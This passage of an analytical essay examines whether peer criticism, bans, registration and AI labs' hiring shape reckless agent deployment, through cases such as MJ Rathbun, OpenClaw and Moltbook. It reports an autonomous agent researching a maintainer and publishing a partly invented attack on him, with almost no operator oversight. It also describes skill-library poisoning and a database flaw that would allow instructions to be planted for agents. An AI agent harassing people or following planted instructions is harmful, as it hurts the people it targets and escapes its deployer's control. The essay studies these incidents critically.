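- the same instructions with ACM's code;
- the instructions, the code and a warning that a reviewer will check the settings and cancel the bonus for any breach;
- the instructions and an account of a real accident with an agent.

The researchers would record how many programmers let the agent send email without approval or read files it did not need. They could offer the same people another job a month later, without a briefing, to see whether any effect lasted. An ethics board would have to approve the deception, and the researchers would have to explain it to the participants afterwards.

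If half the programmers given only technical instructions chose unsafe settings, the researchers would need about 390 people per briefing, or 1,560 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% with another briefing. McNamara and colleagues paid $4,000 to recruit their 105 professionals. At that rate, recruiting 1,560 would cost about $59,000, and paying the programmers would add much more.

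Comparing programmers who only read the code of ethics with programmers who also expected their work to be checked would separate the effect of the code from the effect of enforcing it. If only the expected check made them more careful, an employer or customer would need to enforce ACM's code. If the story of an accident worked as well, professional bodies could start using such stories immediately, even with non-members.

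## Whether deployers change course when peers object

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The story spread quickly among programmers, many of whom were angry at whoever had deployed the agent. Nobody knew who that was, and the deployer left the agent running for another six days. In earlier disputes, where critics could name the deployer or at least an employer, some change often followed within days of a public outcry, although criticism was seldom the only pressure.

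### What the operator of MJ Rathbun did

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that poor AI-assisted submissions were straining the volunteers who review new code, so matplotlib required every submission to involve a person who could show that they understood it. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement with no such person involved. The maintainers had also set that task aside to teach beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself. He closed the submission.

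The agent then looked Shambaugh up online and published an article, partly based on invented details, that accused him of prejudice and of protecting "his little fiefdom". It later published an apology, but the article stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh asked the deployer to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and wrote that he was not upset.

After six days the deployer, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, published an anonymous statement describing a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had clearly thought about risk, but mainly to themselves. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the tool that deleted Summer Yue's emails, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator also switched between models from several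 companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

By the operator's account, they supervised the agent only through replies five to ten words long. The agent had instructions to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and keep a blog, which the operator could read instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator's only instruction about them was "you should act more professional".

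So objections were reaching the operator, but only through an agent instructed to handle them itself. A careless human contributor has to read a maintainer's complaint to answer it, whereas this operator could leave the reply, and even the apology, to the software.

The statement does not explain the six days. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. The operator probably did shut it down, because the agent's blog carried a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". But Shambaugh had also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, so GitHub may have acted first. The inactivity also doesn't show that the operator stopped running agents, since the next one could use another name.

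### Did a person order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The code submission, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent's long, researched posts appeared faster than a person could have written them. But the operator was anonymous, published no activity logs and had an obvious reason to play down their part. The programmer Simon Willison also had doubts about the agent's autonomy when he wrote about the attack (Willison, 2026).

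This evidence is much better at ruling out a human impostor than a human who gave an order. The operator could have sent a one-line command at any point in those 59 hours without leaving a public trace. Shambaugh counts it in the operator's favour that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, since a troll would probably have wanted more trouble. His odds seem reasonable to me as a rough guide, but they come from the man the agent attacked.

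The agent's personality file, known in OpenClaw as a soul document, described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It contained instructions not to "stand down" when the agent was right and not to be an asshole, and nothing in it called for attacks on anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks that exactly how autonomously the agent acted matters little to the public, because personal harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. It matters more to peers who have to choose a penalty, since someone who ordered the attack deserves a much heavier one than someone who failed to read the agent's blog. Even if the operator did not order the attack, which is more likely, they still do badly on aviation's foresight test, because an average programmer would expect trouble from an agent that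 argues with strangers while nobody checks what it writes.

### Why Shambaugh did not expose the operator

In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on was impossible in practice. He later found a few clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself because he did not think "a witch hunt is productive".

His restraint may have helped him learn what happened. He promised not to be angry and asked for the soul document, and the operator supplied it with a description of the set-up. NASA makes a similar bargain with pilots who report their own mistakes. An operator who expected exposure might have deleted everything. But nobody can check an anonymous statement. The operator also faced no known penalty beyond reading unpleasant comments, so others tempted to try the same experiment have little reason to fear the consequences.

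The technology site Ars Technica made a second mistake in the same affair when it published quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He complained on his blog without naming the journalists. The site then withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Ars Technica was using AI to help with an article, not deploying an agent, but its response shows how a publisher behaves when its own name is on the work and its readers can leave.

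### The University of Minnesota's test patches

An older case involved no AI but put a similar burden on volunteers. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent code changes, or patches, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Three of the patches were deliberately faulty, to test whether reviewers would notice, and none of those got into Linux. The researchers used two anonymous Gmail addresses and did not ask permission, because a warning would have put the reviewers on guard.

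The first objections had little effect. When the researchers announced their paper on Twitter that November, several people complained that they had experimented on developers without consent. The conference that had accepted the paper, IEEE S&P (2021), says its chairs then told the researchers to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The organisers later found that the researchers had given the board too little detail.

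In April 2021 the same group sent Linux new patches of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. On 21 April the heads of the computer science department, Heimdahl and Terveen, suspended the research in a statement that mentioned the ban (*Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, 2021). Three days later the researchers apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021). The Linux Foundation had asked them to disclose the faulty patches and withdraw the paper, and they had withdrawn it by 29 April (Corbet, *An update on the UMN affair*, 2021).

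The ban clearly mattered, but largely because it got the researchers' employer, which had the authority to stop them, to act. The ban itself would have done almost nothing to block the original patches, because they came from Gmail addresses. The conference was also planning a vote on whether to retract the paper, partly because its reviewers no longer found the technical claims convincing.

The ban also punished people who had done nothing wrong. The April patches turned out to be poor but honest work. Linux developers rechecked 435 changes linked to the university and found 349 that were correct and 39 that needed fixing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about the ban. One thought Kroah-Hartman should have taken his suspicions to the Linux Foundation's advisory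 board first, while another replied that any project should immediately remove suspicious code to protect its users.

The advisory board offered the university a way to return by asking it to have an experienced developer help check patches internally. It warned that patches would get a "chilly reception" until a review process was in place. On 9 May, board member Kees Cook (2021) thanked the researchers for their apology and their past bug fixes. The affair also changed the rules for other researchers. IEEE S&P announced an ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require consent for experiments on developers.

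### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research, trained a language model on more than three million threads from a 4chan board full of racist and sexist posts. In 2022 he used it to run bots on the same board without identifying them as bots. They wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts in one day. The Next Web reports that he upgraded them, ran them for another day and retired them after more than 30,000 posts.

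Critics were too late to stop the bots, but Kilcher had also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hugging Face at first kept the model available but disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the site. The company cut off access after more than 1,000 downloads, according to Fortune (2022). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would probably have tried to discourage the 4chan experiment if Kilcher had asked beforehand.

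Kilcher did not accept that he had done any harm. In the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, he challenged a critic to name a concrete harm that this model made possible but older models did not. That June, Liang and Reich (2022) circulated a statement that his actions "deserve censure", and 360 people had signed it by 5 July, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The statement quotes Kilcher as calling the release "a prank and light-hearted trolling". Dustin Tran of Google Brain opposed the unrestricted deployment of the bots but thought that such a statement against one independent researcher smelled of "pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*.

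Kilcher kept working in AI after the censure. His Hugging Face profile lists a 2023 paper and membership of OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. He had his own audience and did not depend on the people who signed the letter. Even if he never ran such bots again, that would not show that the censure deterred him, because he may have had no wish to repeat a stunt he had already filmed.

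### Reddit and AI Village

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to measure how persuasive AI could be on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a model had written them, which broke the forum's rules. In some comments the model posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators complained to the university. Its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but did not try to block publication.

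The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer announced that the company would make formal legal demands, and within days the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. The moderators had agreed not to name the researchers, so the public pressure fell mainly on the university. As in Minnesota, the early complaints did not stop the paper, and the researchers dropped it only after a public dispute in which a more powerful organisation intervened. The events came too close together to separate the effect of embarrassment from that of fear of a lawsuit.

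The fastest change of course came from AI Village, a public demonstration in which several agents pursue a shared goal. In December 2025 Sage, the non-profit that runs it, gave the agents the goal of performing acts of kindness. They sent unsolicited emails to well-known open-source programmers, which Willison later called spam. Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received one and posted a furious public response. Within about a day Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

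Sage changed course without an order from an employer or a regulator. But it operates publicly, and it gave up almost nothing by changing because the agents could carry on with other work.

### What moved the deployers

| Case | Could critics identify the deployer? | Sanction | What changed, and how soon | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | No | Online criticism | The agent stopped about a week after the attack | The experiment had run its course, or GitHub acted |
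| Linux test patches, 2020–21 | Yes, once they announced the paper | Ban on the whole university | Research suspended within about a day of the ban, five months after the first objections | The employer's order; a planned retraction vote |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Yes, he publicised it himself | Open letter, loss of access to the model | Hugging Face restricted the model within days, after the bots had stopped | Hugging Face acted, not the deployer |
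| Zurich's Reddit bots, 2025 | The university, but not the researchers | Complaint, then publicity | Researchers dropped publication within days of the publicity | Reddit's legal threat; pressure from the university |
| AI Village, 2025 | Yes | Angry public posts | New instruction to the agents within about a day | The change was cheap |

Kilcher did not back down even though he was identifiable. The researchers in Minnesota and Zurich gave up something valuable, a publication, but in both cases an organisation with power over them or their university had become involved. Criticism alone worked quickly only in the AI Village case, where the critics asked for very little.

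In three of the five cases, the risky activity had ended before most people heard about it. Critics could still affect publication, downloads and future rules, but they could no longer protect the people the bots or patches had already reached. Peers have a better chance of preventing harm if they object while an agent is still running, but MJ Rathbun's operator was the hardest of these deployers to reach.

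These five disputes also can't show how often deployers listen, because they are only the well-known cases. If a colleague had persuaded Marta to restore her approval prompts before the weekend, nobody would have written an article about it. Failures can go unnoticed too. Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that he was lucky the agent had disclosed that it was an AI. Maintainers who receive abuse from an agent posing as a person may assume that a human programmer wrote it.

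Researchers could get a better estimate from GitHub's public records. They could list the openly labelled agents that maintainers have told to stop, then count how many submit code again in the following month, to the same project or elsewhere. They could also compare deployers who use their real names with those who don't, though people who use their real names may be more careful to begin with.

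### Keeping agents out

A project can refuse an agent's work without changing the deployer's mind. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Matplotlib's milder rule allows AI help if a person understands the result, and it let Shambaugh close MJ Rathbun's request as a matter of routine. The rule protected matplotlib's code but did not deter the operator. It was already in force when the agent submitted its code, and the agent moved on to other projects afterwards. Shambaugh still had to deal with the attack.

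The low cost of submitting code explains much of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent submits 200 changes a week to different projects, and maintainers accept 5% of them. If half the projects ban agents, the number accepted falls from ten to five. The deployer spends almost nothing on the 195 rejected changes, so continuing is still worthwhile.

A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents $100 in bitcoin for each submission. If every project charged this fee, the same deployer would owe $20,000 a week and would have good reason to check the work first. A refundable deposit would be fairer to deployers whose agents submit good code. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent might extort the money from someone.

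Projects can also remove the financial reward. At the end of January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. That should discourage people who use agents to earn these payments, but not someone conducting a social experiment.

### Vouching for people

In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project's maintainers list the people they trust and automatically close submissions from everyone else. Maintainers can also denounce people, and projects can use each other's lists.

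Under an ordinary ban, a deployer can open a new account for free and contribute again. Vouching fixes this weakness because the new account cannot contribute until somebody vouches for it. A deployer who has earned that trust therefore has something to lose by letting an agent run unchecked, especially if other projects will see the denunciation. The diamond exchanges used a similar method when they told one another about dealers who had not paid.

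Shared lists can spread mistakes as well. If other projects had automatically copied Kroah-Hartman's ban, every contributor at the University of Minnesota might have lost access to those projects because of patches one group had sent in good faith. Vouching also makes contributing harder for honest beginners. The task MJ Rathbun took was meant to help people no maintainer knew yet.

Vouching can deter programmers who want to build a lasting reputation in open source. For a deployer who only wants to see what an agent will do, it is only a barrier. It protects the project that uses it, but the agent can still try to contribute to a project that has no list of vouched contributors.

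### Registering agents to a responsible person

Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's idea of tying every agent to a legally responsible human would deal more directly with anonymous deployers. Each agent could carry a registration number, like a car. Shambaugh could then have reported MJ Rathbun's number to a registrar, who could have told the operator about the attack straight away. The complaint would have reached a person instead of an agent instructed to answer its own complaints.

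Somebody would have to refuse service to unregistered agents. OpenClaw's builders could not do it reliably, because it is free software and deployers can remove any check. Companies that sell access to models know who pays them, but the operator spread the agent's work across several companies. Other deployers run downloaded models at home. Shambaugh points out that hundreds of thousands of personal computers already have the software and that no central organisation can shut the agents down.

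Websites are in a better position to identify an agent's owner. An agent needs a GitHub account to submit code there, so GitHub could require a verified owner for every agent account. Some sites currently ask for very little. Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account.

An unregistered agent could still pose as a person, and sites would struggle to catch it because they can't reliably detect agents posing as people or people posing as agents. An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. Registration would therefore work better on careless deployers who were willing to follow the rule than on those who meant to do harm. MJ Rathbun's operator labelled the agent openly but took steps to keep the model companies from seeing everything it did, so it is hard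 to guess whether they would have registered.

If only the registrar and the courts could see the names in the register, victims could complain or sue without setting off the witch hunt that Shambaugh wanted to avoid. But other programmers could not refuse to work with someone whose name they didn't know. As a compromise, the registrar could copy the diamond club by forwarding each complaint privately and publishing the owner's name only if the owner ignored it for, say, two days.

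In the inequality for peer sanctions, registration raises the chance that people attribute the harm to the right deployer. It would have made a difference for MJ Rathbun's operator, who was hiding, but not for Kilcher, who publicly disclosed his bots in a video.

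## Whether AI labs reward risky deployment with jobs

A register naming the person behind each agent would help angry programmers find a careless deployer, but it would also help recruiters find that person. A good enough chance of a job could outweigh colleagues' disapproval. Two cases from early 2026 suggest that AI labs do hire such people. OpenAI hired the builder of an agent tool, and Meta hired the founders of a social network for agents. Each hire came within weeks of researchers finding serious security flaws in the product.

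### OpenClaw and Peter Steinberger

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's computer, accepts instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, browse the web and run commands. Summer Yue and the operator of MJ Rathbun used it.

404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes three attacks on the agent that the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly published in late January 2026. He first showed that outsiders could get into agents left exposed to the internet and read their owners' private messages. He then uploaded a "skill", a package of instructions that teaches the agent a new task, to the project's public library. He advertised it as a way to think like Elon Musk, but it displayed a harmless notice that O'Reilly had hacked the user. He used a script to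 add 4,000 false downloads so that the skill would look popular and therefore safe. Finally, he hid code in an image file and got the library's website to run it.

Criminals were also using the library. Jason Meller of the password company 1Password found that a very popular skill called "Twitter" led users to install software that steals data from Apple computers, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*.

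O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger "immediately engaged, started pushing fixes" and did not get defensive. OpenClaw made O'Reilly its lead security adviser and arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware scanning service, to check every skill in the library. The scanner blocks malicious skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rechecks every skill daily. In its announcement, OpenClaw promised an audit of all the code and admitted that scanning would miss a skill that used ordinary language to get an agent to do harm.

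Other experts still thought the tool was dangerous. Three days before OpenAI announced the hire, Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, quoted Ben Seri of Zafran Security: "The only rule is that it has no rules." Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, credited the developers with warning users. But he said they could not easily fix the main problem, the agent's autonomy, because it was also the main attraction.

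On 15 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Steinberger was joining "to drive the next generation of personal agents" (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Altman called him a genius and expected his work to become "core to our product offerings", according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*. Steinberger was the one who mentioned safety, writing that the agent he wanted to build, one that "even my mum can use", would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". OpenClaw remained free and moved to a foundation that OpenAI supports.

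### Moltbook and its founders

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a forum where OpenClaw agents could post and people could only watch. Schlicht boasted that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it, because AI had written everything.

The security firm Wiz took a few minutes to find a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that publishing such a key is normally safe because the database checks what each visitor may see. Moltbook's database had no such check, so the key gave anyone full access. Wiz could read the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to the agents' owners' OpenAI accounts. An attacker could also have rewritten any post and inserted instructions for the thousands of agents that read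 the site.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The site closed the last of the holes at 01:00 the next day, after four rounds of fixes with Wiz's help. O'Reilly had found the same flaw independently. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reports his account that when he offered to help, Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI". Schlicht acknowledged the flaw and reset every agent's key.

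On 10 March Meta said it was buying Moltbook and hiring both founders, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price. In a statement quoted by The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* (2026), Meta praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents and looked forward to "innovative, secure agentic experiences". Meta's Vishal Shah wrote that the team had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*.

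Moltbook's registry did a poor job of tying agents to people. Wiz found that the site could not tell an agent from a person running a script, and that its 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. Still, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh recommend something close to such a registry, and a company may reasonably pay for a good idea that was poorly carried out. The Next Web remarked that the security failures had not proved "disqualifying". The evidence supports that much, but it does not show that Meta wanted people who take risks.

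### What the labs may have been paying for

Steinberger may have been hired for his skill rather than his boldness. According to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026), he spent 13 years building a company whose software displays PDF files on more than a billion devices, and left it with a reported €100 million. In October 2025, before OpenClaw existed, Willison was already recommending Steinberger's guide to programming with agents.

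OpenClaw had also shown that people wanted such a tool. In under three months it attracted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted Steinberger too. Any company that wanted to sell personal agents would have been interested in the creator of the most popular one.

Programming skill explains the Moltbook hires less well, since Schlicht credited AI with the code. But he and Parr came up with a product that millions of people talked about, which also takes talent.

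Popularity can depend partly on risk, though. Seri and Shea-Blymyer both thought people liked OpenClaw partly because it had so few limits. If a builder removes the limits, gains users as a result and then gets a job because of those users, taking the risk has helped the builder get hired, even if the recruiter would have preferred a safer tool. Deterrence depends on how much the risk improves the builder's chances, whatever the recruiter's motives.

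That improvement could be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer with Steinberger's record has a 20% chance of a lab job after releasing a cautious tool and a 25% chance after releasing a risky one. Only the extra five percentage points are a reward for risk.

Moltbook's open database was a different sort of risk, because restricting who could read it would not have made the site less fun. The carelessness did make Moltbook look more impressive. Nothing stopped people from registering agents by the thousand, which inflated the count, and the site's most alarming post, in which agents seemed to be planning a secret language, came from a person exploiting the flaw. But Fortune (2026) reported Wiz's findings on 2 February, five weeks before the deal, so Meta had plenty of time to discount the hype. Launching quickly, while OpenClaw was in the news, may have helped the founders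 more than the flaw did.

The labs could also see how the builders behaved after the warnings. Steinberger gave his most visible critic a position in the project. A recruiter might well have trusted Steinberger more for that, in which case OpenAI was partly rewarding him for listening to his peers.

### Builders and deployers

Steinberger, Schlicht and Parr built software for other people's agents. Schlicht was also partly a deployer, since he let an AI assistant build a live website that held strangers' data. But nobody hired them for deploying an agent the way MJ Rathbun's operator did.

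Meta seems to have treated people who deployed OpenClaw very differently from the person who built it. One Meta executive told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. Yet Meta also reportedly offered to go into business with Steinberger, OpenClaw's builder, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Hired the OpenClaw Guy* (2026). The threat came from one executive, however, and a ban on work laptops protects Meta but not people outside the company.

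Joining a lab may also make a builder safer. Steinberger had been acting as his own legal and security team, was losing up to $10,000 a month and was tired enough to consider deleting the project. OpenAI could give him lawyers, security engineers and managers who can say no. This is only somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's own tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face that July. Supervising Steinberger doesn't restrain the people who use OpenClaw, which anyone can still download. By November 2026, OpenClaw's foundation had a chief architect of its own, Vincent Koc, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

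Such a job can offer more than a salary. In October Steinberger claimed to have spent $10 million in a month on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). He had told an interviewer that he wasn't doing it for the money and wanted to have fun and make an impact. For such a programmer, nearly unlimited use of the best models may be worth more than the pay, and colleagues who disapprove have nothing of similar value to withhold.

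### Labs also hire for caution

The labs were recruiting security specialists in the same months. The table adds three such deals, including one partnership, to the two cases.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Who | Known for | What the lab said it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | OpenAI | Peter Steinberger | OpenClaw | Personal agents |
| 9 March | OpenAI | The Promptfoo team | Tools that test AI systems for security flaws | Security testing for companies' agents |
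| 10 March | Meta | Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr | Moltbook | New ways for agents to connect and work for people |
| June | Meta | Founders and staff of Virtue AI | Security tools for businesses that use AI | Safe and reliable agents |
| 2 November | OpenAI | Cathedral, as a partner | Breaking into Anthropic's systems | Help finding weaknesses in its own defences |

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo one day before Meta confirmed it was buying Moltbook. OpenAI (2026) said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools, and that it would use the technology to catch data leaks and agents that misuse their tools. Meta hired Virtue AI's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, to work on agent security. An internal memo quoted in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* described this work as "foundational" for a company shipping AI to billions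 of people.

A programmer can also get a lab's attention by making agents safer. But these people had built security products, which a recruiter can see and a company can buy. A deployer who gives an agent fewer permissions has nothing to show a recruiter, because the accident never happens. No lab would have heard of Marta if she had left the approval prompts on. People who work on safety can also lose their jobs after a lab hires them, as three researchers did when OpenAI dismissed them that autumn.

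The case of Cathedral, a security start-up, is harder to classify. Anthropic pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems if they follow certain rules. Cathedral used this programme to reach Anthropic's internal messages, job offers and meeting transcripts. Anthropic's Logan Graham called the approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on flaws at several other companies, though he said the most sensitive systems were unaffected. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that it would work with Cathedral to test OpenAI's defences (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*).

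OpenAI was buying a defensive service, and Cathedral already had $160 million from investors, so the break-in may not have won Cathedral the work. Still, Anthropic's complaint evidently did not stop OpenAI from buying. Peer sanction is weak when the peers are competitors, since a competitor may see the same break-in as proof of skill.

### How a few hires could change expectations

People deciding whether to take a risk must guess their chance of reward, and they have mostly heard of the winners. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people release risky agents and three of them get lab jobs. The true chance is 0.3%, but a programmer who has heard of only 20 of those people, including the three who got jobs, would estimate it at 15%.

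The deployer in the earlier example takes the risk if they think the chance of a job offer is above 1.5%. Someone who estimated that chance from famous cases would go ahead, even though the true figure would deter them. The labs could therefore encourage reckless deployment even if they almost never reward it with jobs.

Such hires might also discourage critics, because a programmer may hesitate to denounce somebody who could be interviewing them next year. But news reports about Steinberger's job repeated the security warnings, so some readers will have learned about the dangers from them. Other programmers may have reasonably concluded that labs hire people who make something popular, which isn't a reason to be careless. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest.

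### The author of the Morris worm

Computer professionals had to decide how to treat a talented and reckless programmer long before AI agents existed. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers through flaws in standard Unix software. It reached thousands of machines and disrupted work for many days (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). A court convicted Morris under a new computer crime law and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 (PC Gamer, *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*).

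Computer scientists disagreed about how harshly to treat Robert Morris. In March 1990 Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, nominated Spafford and two organisations for the "most appalling display of classlessness" over a contest called "How High Shall We Hang Robert Morris?" *Happy birthday, Morris Worm!* (Hopkins, 2017) reposted Ritchie's message.

There were good arguments for and against hiring someone like Morris. He plainly understood the flaws better than the people who had left them in place, and PC Gamer now describes the worm as mostly an accident. But hiring him because of the worm would have given other students a reason to write one.

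Waiting removes much of this conflict. Morris later co-founded Viaweb, an early company for building online shops, and became a professor at MIT. By then a court had punished him and years had passed, so people were unlikely to see his career as a reward for the worm. Steinberger's offer came while experts were still publishing warnings about his tool, OpenClaw. He had committed no crime and people chose to install it, so making him wait for years would have been unfair. But a lab could reasonably have waited for the promised audit, or made the offer conditional on it.

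### Financial advisers who keep their careers

American finance offers much better evidence of how often employers forgive misconduct than the case of one famous programmer. Financial advisers must pass exams and register before they can sell securities, much like getting a licence, and the industry's regulator, FINRA, publishes their disciplinary records. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records to follow advisers across the whole country, 1.2 million of them between 2005 and 2015 according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did.

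Employers did punish misconduct. According to NBER's *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, 48% of financial advisers with recent misconduct left their jobs each year. This was 29 percentage points more than among other advisers, so about 19% would probably have left anyway. Advisers were more likely to leave if they had committed fraud or forgery, or if their misconduct had cost more money.

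Other employers then undid part of the punishment. Roughly half of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct found another in the industry within a year (44% in Egan, Matvos and Seru's working paper). Including the 52% of offenders who stayed at their firms, about three-quarters were still working as advisers a year later.

Advisers rehired after misconduct had spent longer out of work, moved to less reputable firms and earned about 10% less, according to NAPA, an association of retirement plan advisers. The firms that hired them tended to have worse records themselves. Egan and his co-authors suggest that some firms "specialize" in misconduct and serve clients who know little about finance. The records are public, but such clients don't know they exist, according to PLANADVISER. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so checking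 the records would have helped firms predict it.

A strict firm therefore protects its own clients, but may push the offender to a lenient firm whose clients are easier to cheat. Similarly, if one AI lab turned away everyone with a record of carelessness, another could hire them. Lenient employers also weaken peer sanctions. If 44% of excluded deployers in the earlier example quickly found equally good work, the expected sanction would fall from $20,000 to $11,200, which is less than the $15,000 the deployer expected to gain and so would no longer deter them.

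Registration did not prevent any of this, because an adviser who remains registered can work for any firm willing to hire them. A regulator can overrule lenient employers only by revoking the licence, as Missouri did with the two Hyatt engineers. Anyone who wants licences for AI work should therefore care at least as much about how often a board would revoke them as about the exam.

The comparison with finance has limits. Misconduct in finance means breaking rules or mistreating a client, whereas Steinberger and Moltbook's founders broke no professional rules because their occupation has none. Egan and his colleagues tracked what happened to offenders and did not test whether the penalties deterred others. Advisers also generally ended up worse off after misconduct, if only slightly. If the builders of risky agents end up better off, AI labs are more forgiving than the finance industry, which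 is well known for being too lenient.

### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could start with every agent tool that reached 1,000 GitHub stars in a given year. Security specialists who knew nothing about the builders' later careers would score how dangerous each tool was at release. The researchers would also record each builder's earlier work, how quickly they fixed reported flaws, and whether a lab hired them within two years.

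Researchers would then compare builders with similar experience whose tools were more or less dangerous. They should do this twice, first ignoring how popular the tools were and then comparing only tools of similar popularity. If the builders of more dangerous tools get more jobs only in the first comparison, labs are rewarding popularity, which danger helps to create. If they get more jobs in both, labs probably value boldness itself or something that comes with it, such as speed.

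Job offers are probably rare, so a difference in hiring rates would be difficult to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% hiring rate from a 2% rate, the researchers would need about 2,300 builders in each group, and there may not be that many. The labs' own files would help by showing which candidates the labs interviewed and rejected, and whether anybody asked about accidents.

An experiment would need fewer people. Researchers could ask recruiters at the labs to rate invented applicants who differed only in their history with agents:

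- one has had no accidents;
- one caused an accident, repaired the damage and published an account of it;
- one caused the same accident and ignored the complaints.

Each recruiter could rate dozens of applications, with the histories assigned at random. Recruiters who know they're being watched may exaggerate how much they care about safety. But if they still rated the third applicant as highly as the second, programmers would have little career reason to listen when peers object.

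A similar study of deployers would be harder, because many of them are anonymous. Researchers could at least ask programmers how likely they think a lab is to hire someone who runs a risky agent, and ask again after the next famous hire. If the estimates rise, the labs are affecting how people behave, even if unintentionally. They could easily counter this by stating in each hiring announcement what the new employee had fixed.
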